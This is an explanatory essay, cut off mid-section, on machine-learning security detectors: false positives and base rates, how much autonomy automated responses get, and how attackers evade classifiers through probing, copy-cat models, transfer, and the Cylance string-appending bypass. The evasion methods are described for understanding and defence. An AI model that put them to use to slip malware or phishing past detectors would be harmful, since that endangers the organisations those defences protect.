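# How adversaries exploit AI errors in security, and how much autonomy automated defences should have

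## Detectors, their errors and the comparison with product recommendation

Security software checks files, messages and network activity for signs of attacks such as malware (programs written to do harm), intrusions (unauthorised use of a computer or network) and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). Even a small office produces more data than its staff could read, so software does the first sorting. A detector is a system that labels each item as malicious or benign.

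The simplest detectors raise an alarm when something matches a signature, a pattern copied from an attack that an analyst has already studied. They work well against those attacks but badly against new ones. Developers train machine-learning detectors on a large collection of labelled examples, from which the program learns which combinations of properties tend to go with which label. The resulting rule also applies to items that nobody has examined before, but it is sometimes wrong.

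A detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive is something benign that it labels malicious, and a false negative is something malicious that it labels benign. Other machine learning products make comparable mistakes, and their users mostly tolerate them. In security, mistakes tend to do more harm, and attackers exploit them. Both facts affect how to test a detector and how far a defensive system should act on a detector's label before a person has checked it.

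### From a score to an alert

One common kind of detector measures a file, such as a Windows program attached to an email, without running it. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides measurements of more than 3.2 million files, along with working detectors. Its code converts a Windows file into 2,568 numbers. Some record the file's size and how random its bytes look. Others record the header fields that tell Windows how to load the program, the state of its digital signature, and whether it contains any of 76 strings or patterns that might hint at its behaviour. Another 88 record errors and warnings from a standard tool that tries to read the file, because many malicious files no longer parse correctly after their makers have compressed or altered them.

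None of these measurements is enough on its own to tell whether a file is malicious, because many legitimate programs have no signature and legitimate developers also compress their software. The detector therefore combines them. Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM, which builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds their outputs into one score. A higher score means the file is more like the malicious examples.

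Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score at which the detector raises an alert. If the attachment scores 0.93 and the threshold is 0.90, the security team gets an alert. If the threshold is 0.95, the team gets no alert, even though the file and the model are the same.

Joyce and colleagues trained their model on a year of files and tested it on 606,000 files from the following twelve weeks, half of them malicious. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. A file counted as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as benign if none did on a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. The researchers excluded files that fell in between, which probably makes the test a little easier than daily practice. At a threshold where 1% of the benign files triggered an alert, the model caught 94.48% of the malicious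 ones. That amounts to about 3,000 false positives and 16,700 false negatives.

Lowering the threshold would catch some of those 16,700 files, but it would also flag more legitimate ones. Some malware scores lower than some legitimate software, so no single cut-off separates the two, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Better measurements, more training data or a better model can reduce both kinds of error by making the scores overlap less.

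Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed the two extremes of the trade-off between catching intrusions and avoiding false alarms. A detector that flags every event catches every intrusion but also flags all benign activity, while one that never raises an alarm has no false positives but catches nothing. Every practical setting lies between these points on a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

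Administrators choose a point on the curve when they select a protection level. *Specify the cloud protection level*, Microsoft's guide to the settings for its Defender antivirus, warns that higher blocking levels make false positives more likely. The strictest level, "zero tolerance", blocks every unknown executable, whether it is malware or legitimate software. This is close to Axelsson's first extreme, but an organisation might still want it on a machine whose software never changes.

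The trade-off between detections and false positives also matters when reading a vendor's figures. NIST (2003), the US standards institute, warned that testers must use the same configuration to measure both. Otherwise they could report the detection rate from a strict setting alongside the false positive rate from a lenient one, a combination the detector can't achieve in any single configuration.

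### From an alert to a response

Now that the attachment has crossed the threshold, the alert goes, in a larger organisation, to the security operations centre, the team that watches the organisation's systems and handles alerts. Some of this work is automatic. Microsoft's *Overview of automated investigations* describes software that examines the evidence around an alert and labels each piece "malicious", "suspicious" or "no threats found". If the same file is on other devices, the software adds them to the investigation. Once ten or more devices have been added this way, a person must approve any further expansion.

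When a detector judges a file malicious, the response may be to quarantine it so that it can no longer run. Broader responses include blocking the network address from which an attack seems to come, or isolating a whole computer from the network. A response is automatic if the system takes the action itself, but how much control people have over it can vary.

With a person in the loop, someone approves each action before it happens. The software prepares to quarantine a file, for example, and lists the action for approval. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes such a setting in the company's business security product. If no one responds within seven days, the software treats the action as rejected and leaves the file alone.

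With a person on the loop, the system acts within set limits while someone watches and can stop it. A middle setting in the same product resembles this, though it leaves the watching to the customer. The software quarantines files in ordinary folders by itself but asks before it touches core folders such as the Windows directory, presumably because removing the wrong file there could disable the machine. This limit is a simple example of an action envelope, the class of actions that an accountable person has authorised a system to take by itself.

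When people are out of the loop, the system acts and they learn of it afterwards, if at all. Microsoft's "full automation" setting removes malicious files without asking and records each action in a history. Staff can use the history to undo an action and restore the earlier state, which is called rollback. Whether this setting puts people on the loop or out of it depends on the organisation. A team is roughly on the loop if it keeps the history open during the working day and steps in when something looks wrong, while a small firm where nobody has ever opened the history is out of it.

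The harm from a false positive depends on the person's role. An analyst in the loop spends a few minutes on a harmless attachment and rejects the quarantine. With the person out of the loop, the system removes a program that somebody needs from their laptop, and it stays missing until they complain. The person's role makes no difference to a false negative, at least at this step, because the detector raised no alert and there is nothing to approve or stop.

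### Why most alerts can be false

Whether a false positive rate of 1% is low enough depends on the base rate, the share of examined items that are malicious. In most security data that share is tiny.

The standard worked example comes from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the journal version of the earlier paper. Axelsson imagines a site with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions happen each day and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records are malicious, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. The detector catches 70% of them, which gives 14 correct alerts. How useful its alerts are then depends on how many of the other 999,980 records it flags by mistake.

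If the detector wrongly flags one benign record in 100,000, it adds about 10 false alerts to the 14 real ones, so 58% of its alerts are about real attacks. This share is the detector's precision, which Axelsson calls the Bayesian detection rate. If the detector wrongly flags one benign record in 1,000, it adds about 1,000 false alerts, and its precision falls to 1.4%.

| False positive rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
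|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | 100 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 14 | 10,000 | 0.14% |

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. Write b for the base rate, d for the share of attacks that the detector catches and f for the false positive rate. Then

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is very small, 1 − b is almost 1, so the false positive term is much larger than the true positive term unless f is also very small. Catching more attacks therefore barely raises precision. At one false positive per 1,000 benign records, a detector that caught all 20 malicious records would have a precision of only about 2%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, with detection still at 70%, raises precision to 12%.

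Axelsson made up the site and its two intrusions a day, and acknowledges in the 1999 version that the underlying probabilities are subjective, so the exact percentages don't describe a real network. The same false positive rate does less damage in an office mailbox that receives a lot of spam, because the base rate there is far higher than in a server log. The argument depends only on attacks being rare among the things a detector examines. Axelsson expected them to become even rarer, because faster computers would produce more log data while intrusions would probably not increase as quickly.

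The detector tested by Joyce and colleagues would also be much less precise where malware is rare. Half of their test files were malicious, so at the 1% false positive rate about 99% of the alerts were correct. If only 100 of 100,000 files were malicious, the same detector with the same two error rates would catch about 94 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so only about 9% of its alerts would be correct. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%.

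Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties, and thought this person would soon learn to ignore a detector whose alarms were mostly false. The evidence came from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants; as of 2000, nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Axelsson also cites old security advice that the time to get past an electronic alarm is during normal working hours, when false alarms have made the guards careless.

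Detection is difficult because malicious files are rare and because some are much harder to recognise than others. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first but at least five flagged later. They scored their detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The detector scored 0.9971 on the ordinary test files and 0.5722 on the initially missed files mixed with the benign test files.

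Part of that drop comes from the smaller share of malicious files, which made up half of the ordinary test and only about 2% of the harder one. A separate trial suggests that this is not the main cause. In a similar test with 2,709 files from malware families absent from the detector's training data, the malicious share was even smaller, under 1%, yet the score was 0.8992. So the files that evaded the antivirus products were difficult to detect in themselves. The test does not show whether their makers designed them to evade detection, because the researchers selected them for having evaded the products, not for how they were made.

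### The comparison with product recommendation

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning did so well in fields such as product recommendation while so few organisations relied on it to find intrusions in their networks. One reason they gave was that errors do more harm in intrusion detection.

A shop that recommends the wrong book loses, at most, the sale that a better suggestion might have brought. Sommer and Paxson suggested that an occasional unlikely guess may even help, by leading customers to something they would not have looked for. Errors in intrusion detection are more serious, whether they are false alarms or missed intrusions. A false alarm takes up the time of a skilled analyst, who has to investigate to find out that nothing happened. A single missed intrusion can compromise an organisation,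 because an attacker who controls one computer may be able to reach the rest.

A recommender that shows ten products and sells one has a precision of 10%, and the shop may be very happy with that. At Axelsson's precision of 1.4%, analysts work through about 70 false alerts for each real one. If each false alert took ten minutes, that would be about twelve hours of work.

Sommer and Paxson were writing in 2010 about network intrusion detection, especially systems that flag departures from normal activity. Their point about the consequences of errors was a warning about how much accuracy the job demands, not evidence that machine learning cannot do it. Defenders have since adopted machine learning widely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists intrusion detection, alert sorting and malware classification among the tasks that machine learning now drives.

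Ghanem adds that, regardless of how much harm a single error does, attackers look for a defence's mistakes and will reuse any they find, whereas a recommender's mistake affects "a user who shrugs".

Attackers can succeed more often than a detector's error rate suggests. Joyce and colleagues' detector missed about 5.5% of the malicious files in the main test, so an attacker who picks a file at random from the same collection has about a 5.5% chance of getting it through. But an attacker who has found one of the missed files can send it to a thousand organisations, and it will get through wherever the same detector with the same threshold is the only defence. A shop's recommender may also be wrong about 5.5% of its customers, but those customers do not spread the error to others. How attackers find a file the detector misses, and how often they try, are separate questions.

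The contrast is less clean than Ghanem makes it. The user who shrugs at a bad recommendation is the customer, but a dishonest seller who wants a product at the top of the list has good reason to study how the recommender goes wrong. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) describes the usual approach, in which an attacker creates fake users who give fake ratings. Corrupting the data a system learns from in this way is called poisoning, or shilling in the older recommender literature, and researchers had been studying it for more than a decade by 2018. Early attacks followed rules of thumb. Later ones fitted the fake ratings to the particular type of recommender, or faked visits so that the same customers seemed to be viewing two unrelated products.

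Research has continued on both attacks and defences. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey, traces a shift from hand-made attacks to more sophisticated ones, some of which interfere with the training process. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) studies machine-written fake reviews. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that first picks out suspicious accounts by behavioural signs that take little computation to check. A language model then reads the products' titles and descriptions and checks whether the account's behaviour makes sense. The system works as a detector and can err in the same two ways, by flagging an enthusiastic customer with odd tastes or by passing a careful fake.

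So recommenders have adversaries too, and Ghanem's difference is one of degree. Sommer and Paxson's point about the harm errors cause is stronger. A successful shilling campaign cheats some buyers and takes business from honest sellers, but it seldom gives the attacker control of the shop. The attacker also usually needs many fake accounts to shift a ranking, whereas one malicious file that a detector misses may be enough to start an intrusion.

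Spam filters lie somewhere between the two. Spammers rewrite their messages to get through, as malware authors rework their files, yet Sommer and Paxson counted spam filters among the successes of machine learning in security. They attributed this partly to the unequal harm done by the filters' errors. Hiding a job offer or an invoice does real damage, while letting an advertisement through wastes a second and a click. Designers can therefore set the threshold high, catching the obvious spam and letting doubtful mail pass. Phishing arrives in the same inbox and makes this approach risky, because a doubtful message that gets through may be used to steal an employee's password.

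## The view that attackers will find and reuse a detector's errors

A detector's error rate, such as the 5.5% of malicious files that Joyce and colleagues' model missed, is an average over a test collection. An attacker can send a different mix of files, and needs only one that works and gets past the detector.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, explained the statistics behind this. Training looks for the model with the lowest expected loss,

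r(h) = E[loss(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

where h is the model, x an input, y its true label and D the distribution from which inputs come. Test accuracy estimates the same kind of average. Inputs that are rare under D hardly affect it, so a model can be wrong about a great many of them and still score well. In the extreme case it could reach 100% accuracy while mislabelling inputs that have zero probability under D. The estimate also holds only while the inputs in real use come from D, and attackers, who decide what to send, can change that.

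Suppose one malicious file in 100,000 has an odd internal layout and the detector misses every such file. Those files add a thousandth of a percentage point to the miss rate, which no tester would notice. If an attacker learns of the layout and can give it to any file, the miss rate against that attacker is 100%.

### From a game to a search problem

In *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace this view to work on spam filters in 2004. They object to the habit of dating it from 2014, when a paper showed that barely visible changes to a picture could fool image-recognition networks.

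*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The spammer gains something each time a message gets through but loses something with every change to it, since a message that no longer sells the product is worthless. So the spammer looks for the disguise that gets past the filter with the smallest loss, and uses it if that loss is less than the gain. Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, with a filter that used naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence from individual words.

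| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter (of 481) | Spam missed by a filter that expects the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | |
| Adds up to 20 innocent words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds up to 200 characters of innocent words | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words to each message raised the miss rate from about 20% to 100%. The number of legitimate messages the ordinary filter blocked stayed at two throughout, so an administrator who watched only for complaints about lost mail would have seen no change.

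The seemingly reassuring results in the last column depend on a generous assumption. Dalvi and colleagues gave each side full knowledge of the other's costs and methods, so the improved filter could predict exactly which disguise the spammer would choose. They also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer adding words each time, and it never settled. Once the filter had learned that certain innocent words now appeared in spam, the spammer dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. As a result, the filter's performance swung between two levels.

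A real spammer doesn't know the filter's internal weights. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek therefore asked how much an attacker could find out by experiment. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can send test messages to an account behind the filter to see which arrive. The attacker tries to find a message that the filter accepts and that differs as little as possible from the one they would like to send.

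Lowd and Meek studied linear filters, which give each word a weight and block a message when the total passes a threshold. When all word changes count equally, their method always finds a disguise that needs at most twice as many changes as the smallest possible one, and the number of tests it needs grows only polynomially with the number of words. They also proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect whether such a filter blocks a message is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general. The attacker doesn't need to solve that problem, because a good disguise can be fairly easy to find even though it may be infeasible to work out how the filter treats every word.

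Lowd and Meek trained two filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. The attacker could change only ordinary English words. With a list of the 1,000 most common ones, the median successful search took about 25,000 test messages and 34 word changes against the naive Bayes filter, and about 10,000 messages and 12 changes against the maximum entropy filter. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the medians fell to 23 and 10 changes, but the number of test messages rose to 261,000 and 119,000.

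A mail provider might well notice so many messages going to one mailbox. But Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expected that an attacker who knew something about spam could succeed with far fewer. They left open whether what the attacker learned would still be useful against a filter that its owner retrains often.

### Kinds of attack on a learning system

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks by whether the attacker can influence the data the system learns from, and by whether the attacker aims to get something past the system or to cause so many errors that it becomes useless. Later work, including Biggio and Roli's review, has largely kept this classification.

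| | Aim: get an intrusion through | Aim: make the detector useless |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker corrupts the training data (poisoning) | Teach the detector to accept the intrusion | Cause so many errors that staff switch the detector off |
| Attacker leaves the training alone | Find an intrusion that the detector already accepts (evasion) | Find inputs that the detector gets wrong, and send them in quantity |

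Evasion is the main subject here. Poisoning becomes a particular concern when a detector retrains itself automatically on whatever it has recently seen.

Barreno and colleagues also distinguished attackers by how selective they are. An attacker who needs to get one particular program into one particular company has a narrow target, while one who will use any malware against anybody can search much more widely and succeeds as soon as any file gets past any detector. A detector may therefore work well against the first attacker and badly against the second.

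The idea has since become standard. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists evading malware detectors as one way attackers stay hidden, but a catalogue entry doesn't show how often this happens.

### Probing, copying, transfer and reuse

An attacker looking for a file the detector will miss needs feedback, and the obvious source is the live system. Barreno and colleagues point out that even a message such as "Request denied" provides feedback, and that somebody who sends enough requests can gradually map what the system accepts. Without any idea of how the detector works, an attacker could need an impractical number of probes, proportional to the size of the whole space of possible inputs, but a few well-chosen probes may be enough for one who knows the learning method. Barreno and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers do know it.

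Attackers take a risk when they probe a live system, because the defender may be watching. Barreno and colleagues suggested that defenders look for a sudden cluster of inputs close to the line between "malicious" and "benign", since ordinary users would have little reason to produce one. They called their defences speculative, and expected this one to lead to an arms race like the one that had already developed over port scans, which attackers use to look for ways into a network.

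Attackers can avoid that risk by testing against a copy of the detector. If it is a commercial product, they can buy it and try files on their own computer, where the defender can't see the attempts. If they can't get the product, they can train a substitute model on similar data and, where possible, use the real detector's verdicts as labels. Biggio and Roli group attackers by how much they know about the model, from everything to almost nothing, but add that attackers always know something. An attacker must at least know what kind of evidence the detector uses, because adding code that never runs may change the verdict of a detector that reads files but won't affect one that watches what programs do.

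Proofpoint's email filter is a documented example. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, records that the filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it handled. An attacker could collect those scores, build a "copy-cat" model, and learn from it how to write emails that would score well. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) pointed out that customers commonly use this engine together with a second scoring service. For those customers, a message that passed the copied engine would still have to pass the second service.

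An evasion that works on a substitute is useful only if it also works on the real detector. This often happens, and researchers call it transfer. Two models that learned the same task from similar data tend to separate malicious from benign inputs in similar ways, so they share some errors. Biggio and Roli report that in their 2013 experiment, attacks made against a substitute trained on different data from the target also worked on the target with high probability. In a case recorded in PromptRiskDB, a database of threats to AI, researchers altered malware files to get past a proxy model, and most of the files also got past an antimalware model that the researchers had not used in altering them.

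The attacker can also make transfer more likely. Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that flips a model's verdict, which is what much research looks for. An attacker with a copy of the detector can keep changing a file until the copy classifies it as benign with high confidence, which presumably leaves some room for differences between the copy and the real detector.

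After that, the attacker can reuse the file, or the trick behind it, at every installation of the detector until the maker finds out and sends a fix. The search takes the same effort whether the attacker uses the result against one target or thousands.

### How many tries it takes

A short formula shows why repeated tries matter. Let e be the chance that the detector misses any one try, and k the number of tries. The detector catches a single try with probability 1 − e. If the tries are independent, it catches all of them with probability (1 − e)^k, so the chance that at least one gets through is

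1 − (1 − e)^k

| Tries | e = 1% | e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 5,000 | practically 100% | 99.3% |

If a detector's miss rate is e, an attacker needs 1/e tries on average, which is 100 at a miss rate of 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Cutting the miss rate to a tenth is hard for the detector's developer, but the tenfold increase in tries may take the attacker only a few hours of computing if a program generates them and runs them against a private copy of the product. If each try has to be a real attack on a monitored network, even 100 may be far too many, because the first failures would alert the defenders.

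The formula holds only if each try has the same chance of success and the attacker learns nothing about the next result from the last one. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, so the formula's answer could be too high or too low.

An attacker's tries tend to resemble each other. Someone who makes 500 slightly different versions of one program may find that the detector catches them all because of one feature that none of the changes touched. Suppose that for one program in ten, each new version has a 10% chance of getting through, while for the other nine no version ever does. The average miss rate is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 500 versions of one randomly chosen program now gets at least one through about 10% of the time, instead of 99.3%. Lowd and Meek saw something like this. In 16.3% of their runs against the naive Bayes filter and 27.6% against the other, the attacker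 never found a single word that could change the verdict, and the medians above leave those runs out. Their remedy was to start again from a different pair of messages. An attacker who doesn't need a particular message to get through can do that, which restores much of the independence that the formula needs.

Attackers also learn from their results, which makes them faster than the formula suggests. One example is a detector for malicious PDF documents that Šrndić and Laskov built in 2013. Biggio and Roli recount that the most aggressive evasion Šrndić and Laskov could devise succeeded in only 0.025% of cases. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the model was robust because it was non-linear and hard to invert. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack was suited to linear models. They and their colleagues then designed an attack for non-linear models that uses the gradient of the detector's score,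 the direction in which small changes to a file move the score fastest. Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to show that non-linear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

So e depends on how the attacker generates the tries as well as on the detector, and the miss rate on a standard test collection is only a rough estimate of it. The table mainly shows how quickly a small chance adds up when tries take little effort, and the 99.3% is not a forecast.

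### The Cylance case

In July 2019, two researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that relied mainly on a neural network. They had found that the network gave far too much weight to certain text that occurs in legitimate software. Adding this text to a malicious file was often enough to make the product accept it. The malicious code did not have to change, so the same method worked on many unrelated malicious programs.

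*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, says the bypass reportedly worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, but on 50% in Cylance's internal tests. The higher figure comes from the researchers. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reported that about 84% of a sample of 384 files got through, and Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) gives 88.54% for the most successful version.

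The gap between 50% and 85% matters less than it seems. The CERT Coordination Center judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. At Cylance's figure of 50%, an attacker with five different malicious programs would have a 97% chance of getting at least one through, if the results were independent.

SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the work took about a week, including the blog post. The researchers had picked Cylance partly because it was easy to download. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike's competing product and found that harder. Access therefore influenced which detector they examined, and the products they didn't examine may or may not have had similar flaws.

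The cause of the flaw is less certain. The researchers found that Cylance had added a list of exceptions for particular families of legitimate programs, and guessed that it was meant to prevent false positives. They suspected that later training had made the main model score text from such programs too favourably. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the company might well have "overestimated the goodness" of some attributes of good files. If the guess is right, an effort to reduce false positives created a large new class of false negatives, which ordinary testing would have missed because malware doesn't normally contain text from that kind of software.

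Cylance began sending out a fix on 21 July, three days after the researchers published. The fix added controls to the part of the product that reads files, to detect manipulation and keep it from affecting the score. It also changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

Cylance considered the problem fully solved. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the specific text that the researchers had used and to make similar tricks harder to find, but it did not expect an easy solution. It reasoned that machine learning models often rely too heavily on a few details, so the remaining features would almost certainly give attackers enough to exploit. It inferred this from other fields, where people had already fooled similar neural networks that recognise faces or read road scenes. The centre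 knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such deception harder. The PDF attacks that Biggio and Roli had reviewed two years earlier suggest that file structure doesn't prevent it.

The researchers and the company also disagreed about how general the bypass was. Skylight called it universal, while Cylance wrote in a public response, quoted by SearchSecurity, that it misled the model only "in limited circumstances". A success rate between 50% and 85% fits neither description well. On 7 September, about seven weeks after publication, Skylight wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight could not check this.

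Researchers did this to test vendors' claims about AI. The case shows that a small team could find a reusable error in a widely sold product within days. It provides no evidence on whether criminals go to that trouble.

### Why similar detectors make an evasion more valuable

Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a detector that misses 1% of malicious files. If the detectors fail independently, a malicious file picked at random gets into about ten organisations. If the organisations all run the same detector, the file gets into either all 1,000 or none, but the average is still ten, so average error rates would be the same in both cases.

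The difference appears when the attacker can test files before sending them. If 1,000 organisations share one detector, an attacker with a copy can test files until one passes, then send that file to all of them. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that anyone with access to a public classifier can make sure in advance that every deployment of it will accept an intrusion. If the search takes a forty-hour week, as it roughly did for Cylance, the attacker spends less than two and a half minutes per target. With 1,000 unrelated detectors, the attacker would have to repeat the search for each one or rely on files that pass one detector also passing others.

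Using a second detector helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Ghanem gives a formula for this, written for one AI model that produces software and another that checks it, and the same algebra applies to two detectors that examine the same file. Let m₁(x) and m₂(x) be the chances that each detector misses file x. If the two err independently on any given file, then

chance that both miss = E[m₁] × E[m₂] + Cov(m₁, m₂)

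The covariance is positive when the files that are hard for one detector are also hard for the other. If each detector misses 5% of files and the covariance is zero, only 0.25% get past both, and an attacker who tries files at random needs 400 tries on average. If the two detectors always give the same verdict, the second adds no protection, so 5% still get through and the attacker needs only 20 tries on average.

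Buying from two vendors doesn't guarantee a low covariance. Ghanem notes that models from different companies may have learned from overlapping public data, and that the same inputs tend to fool models built from a common base. Malware detectors may also share errors through their labels. Joyce and colleagues took their labels from antivirus products, so any model trained on the collection would have learned to treat malware that all of those products missed as harmless. But the measurements Ghanem cites mostly concern language models that write or judge code, so they don't establish how much the errors of commercial malware detectors overlap.

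The CERT Coordination Center advised customers to add other kinds of protection, such as a check at the email server or on the network, and developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning. The Skylight researchers recommended much the same. Permeh replied in Vice that Cylance did use signatures and fixed rules, but that the machine-learning verdict took precedence. An extra layer does little to stop an evasion if the layer the attacker has fooled can overrule it.

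Uniformity also helps defenders. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged that a detector learning from many organisations can adapt to a new attack sooner than one trained on a single organisation's small supply of data. Repairs also spread quickly, and Cylance's customers received theirs automatically once their computers connected to the company's servers. But that repair came within days because the researchers had announced what they found. Permeh said that Cylance normally retrained its models only about every six months, so an attacker who kept quiet might have had much of that time to use the same trick.

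## The sceptics' case that crafted evasion is rare, and the field evidence

A bypass like the one for Cylance takes skilled people about a week to find, and much of the security industry doubts that many attackers go to that trouble. Sommer and Paxson gave the reason in 2010, arguing that exploiting the quirks of a particular model takes a lot of effort, time and expertise, while most attackers break into whatever sites they find vulnerable. They accepted that evasion is, in theory, what most clearly separates intrusion detection from other uses of machine learning, but concluded that the risk of a sophisticated evasion is small in many environments. They thought developers should first deal with the other difficulties of using machine learning, which do more harm to a detector's everyday performance.

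The sceptics' argument holds only if crafting an evasion takes a lot of work compared with the alternatives and most attackers don't care whom they hit. A crafted evasion here is one that somebody found by studying or systematically testing a particular detector. A phisher who blurs a logo on the hunch that this might confuse a filter is also evading it, but with hardly any work. Some people who call evasion rare mean only the crafted kind.

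### Whether crafting an evasion pays

In July 2022, Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, explained on Twitter why resisting crafted inputs wasn't a first priority there. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reprints the exchange that followed with Battista Biggio, co-author of the *Wild Patterns* review. Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, asked why anyone should prioritise these attacks when detectors already missed so many attacks of more common kinds. He added that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that generates many different attacks with no obvious mark in common, not finding an evasion. Berlin bet that if somebody used most of the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours and the attacker would have to rewrite the tool.

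Biggio answered that it depends, because alterations such as adding sections to a file are legitimate. But he agreed that a complete commercial product is harder to bypass than a single model, and said the research was only meant to show that some designs are much less secure than others. Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides had a point and were talking about different attackers. Berlin had in mind large-scale attacks, which give a vendor plenty of examples from which to work out a pattern. In many research papers, the attacker is subtle and may send one file to one company.

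The economics can be put in a line of algebra. Let q₀ be the chance that a cheap trick succeeds against a target, q₁ the chance that a crafted evasion does, n the number of targets, g the average gain from each success and C the extra cost of crafting. Crafting pays when

(q₁ − q₀) × n × g > C

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 targets and gains $100 from each success, and crafting would raise the success rate from 5% to 15%. The extra 100 successes would bring in $10,000. Crafting is therefore worthwhile if the skilled work costs $2,000, but not if it costs $15,000. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that the sceptics' conclusion depends on q₀ as well as on C. When cheap tricks already work well, crafting adds little. If defenders learn to stop them, crafting becomes more attractive, so even if it is rare today, it may not stay rare.

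A 2021 contest gives some idea of C. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same to a visitor but got past seven machine-learning detectors, each of which returned a score. In the organisers' data, which Apruzzese and colleagues obtained, four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The first three each needed far fewer queries for the whole task than Lowd and Meek's method had typically used on a single spam message.

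The number of queries is a poor measure of the work involved, though. One person finished in 12 days with 608 queries, while the winning pair used 320 but sent their last entry on day 42. The winners were partly waiting to see how the others did, so the 42 days overstate their effort. The team with almost 10,000 queries had probably automated the search and may have spent the least time. Twelve days of expert work is a lot for one phishing campaign, but not for an evasion that works against thousands of organisations.

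### Altered attacks still have to work

An attacker can't change an attack freely, because the altered version still has to work. Network intrusion detectors often use summary measurements of each connection, such as the number of packets, the total number of bytes and the average packet size. Suppose a connection has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, an average of 500 bytes per packet. A purely mathematical attack on the model might get the connection past the detector by lowering the average to 200 and leaving the other two numbers the same, but no real connection can have that combination of values. An attacker who sends smaller packets must send more of them or move less data, and either change may make the detector more likely to flag the connection.

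*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) lists these linked measurements among the reasons gradient-based attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors. A real attacker can't read the gradients of a model inside someone else's network, and the detectors aren't open to outside queries. The paper calls simple blind changes, which require no queries or knowledge of the model, the most practical attacks and trivially easy to generate. Its scepticism is therefore limited to gradient-based attacks. Its point about access is also weaker for antivirus software, which attackers can often buy and study on their own machines.

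Attackers can change files more freely than network connections. A malicious program must still run after it is changed, but it runs just as well with extra material attached that it never uses. In the Cylance case, attaching such material was enough to evade detection.

A phishing page has to fool a person as well as a detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested whether such pages fool people by asking 470 participants to judge 15 screenshots of web pages each. Half saw legitimate pages mixed with ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw legitimate pages mixed with evasive ones, four from the researchers' laboratory and four from real phishers.

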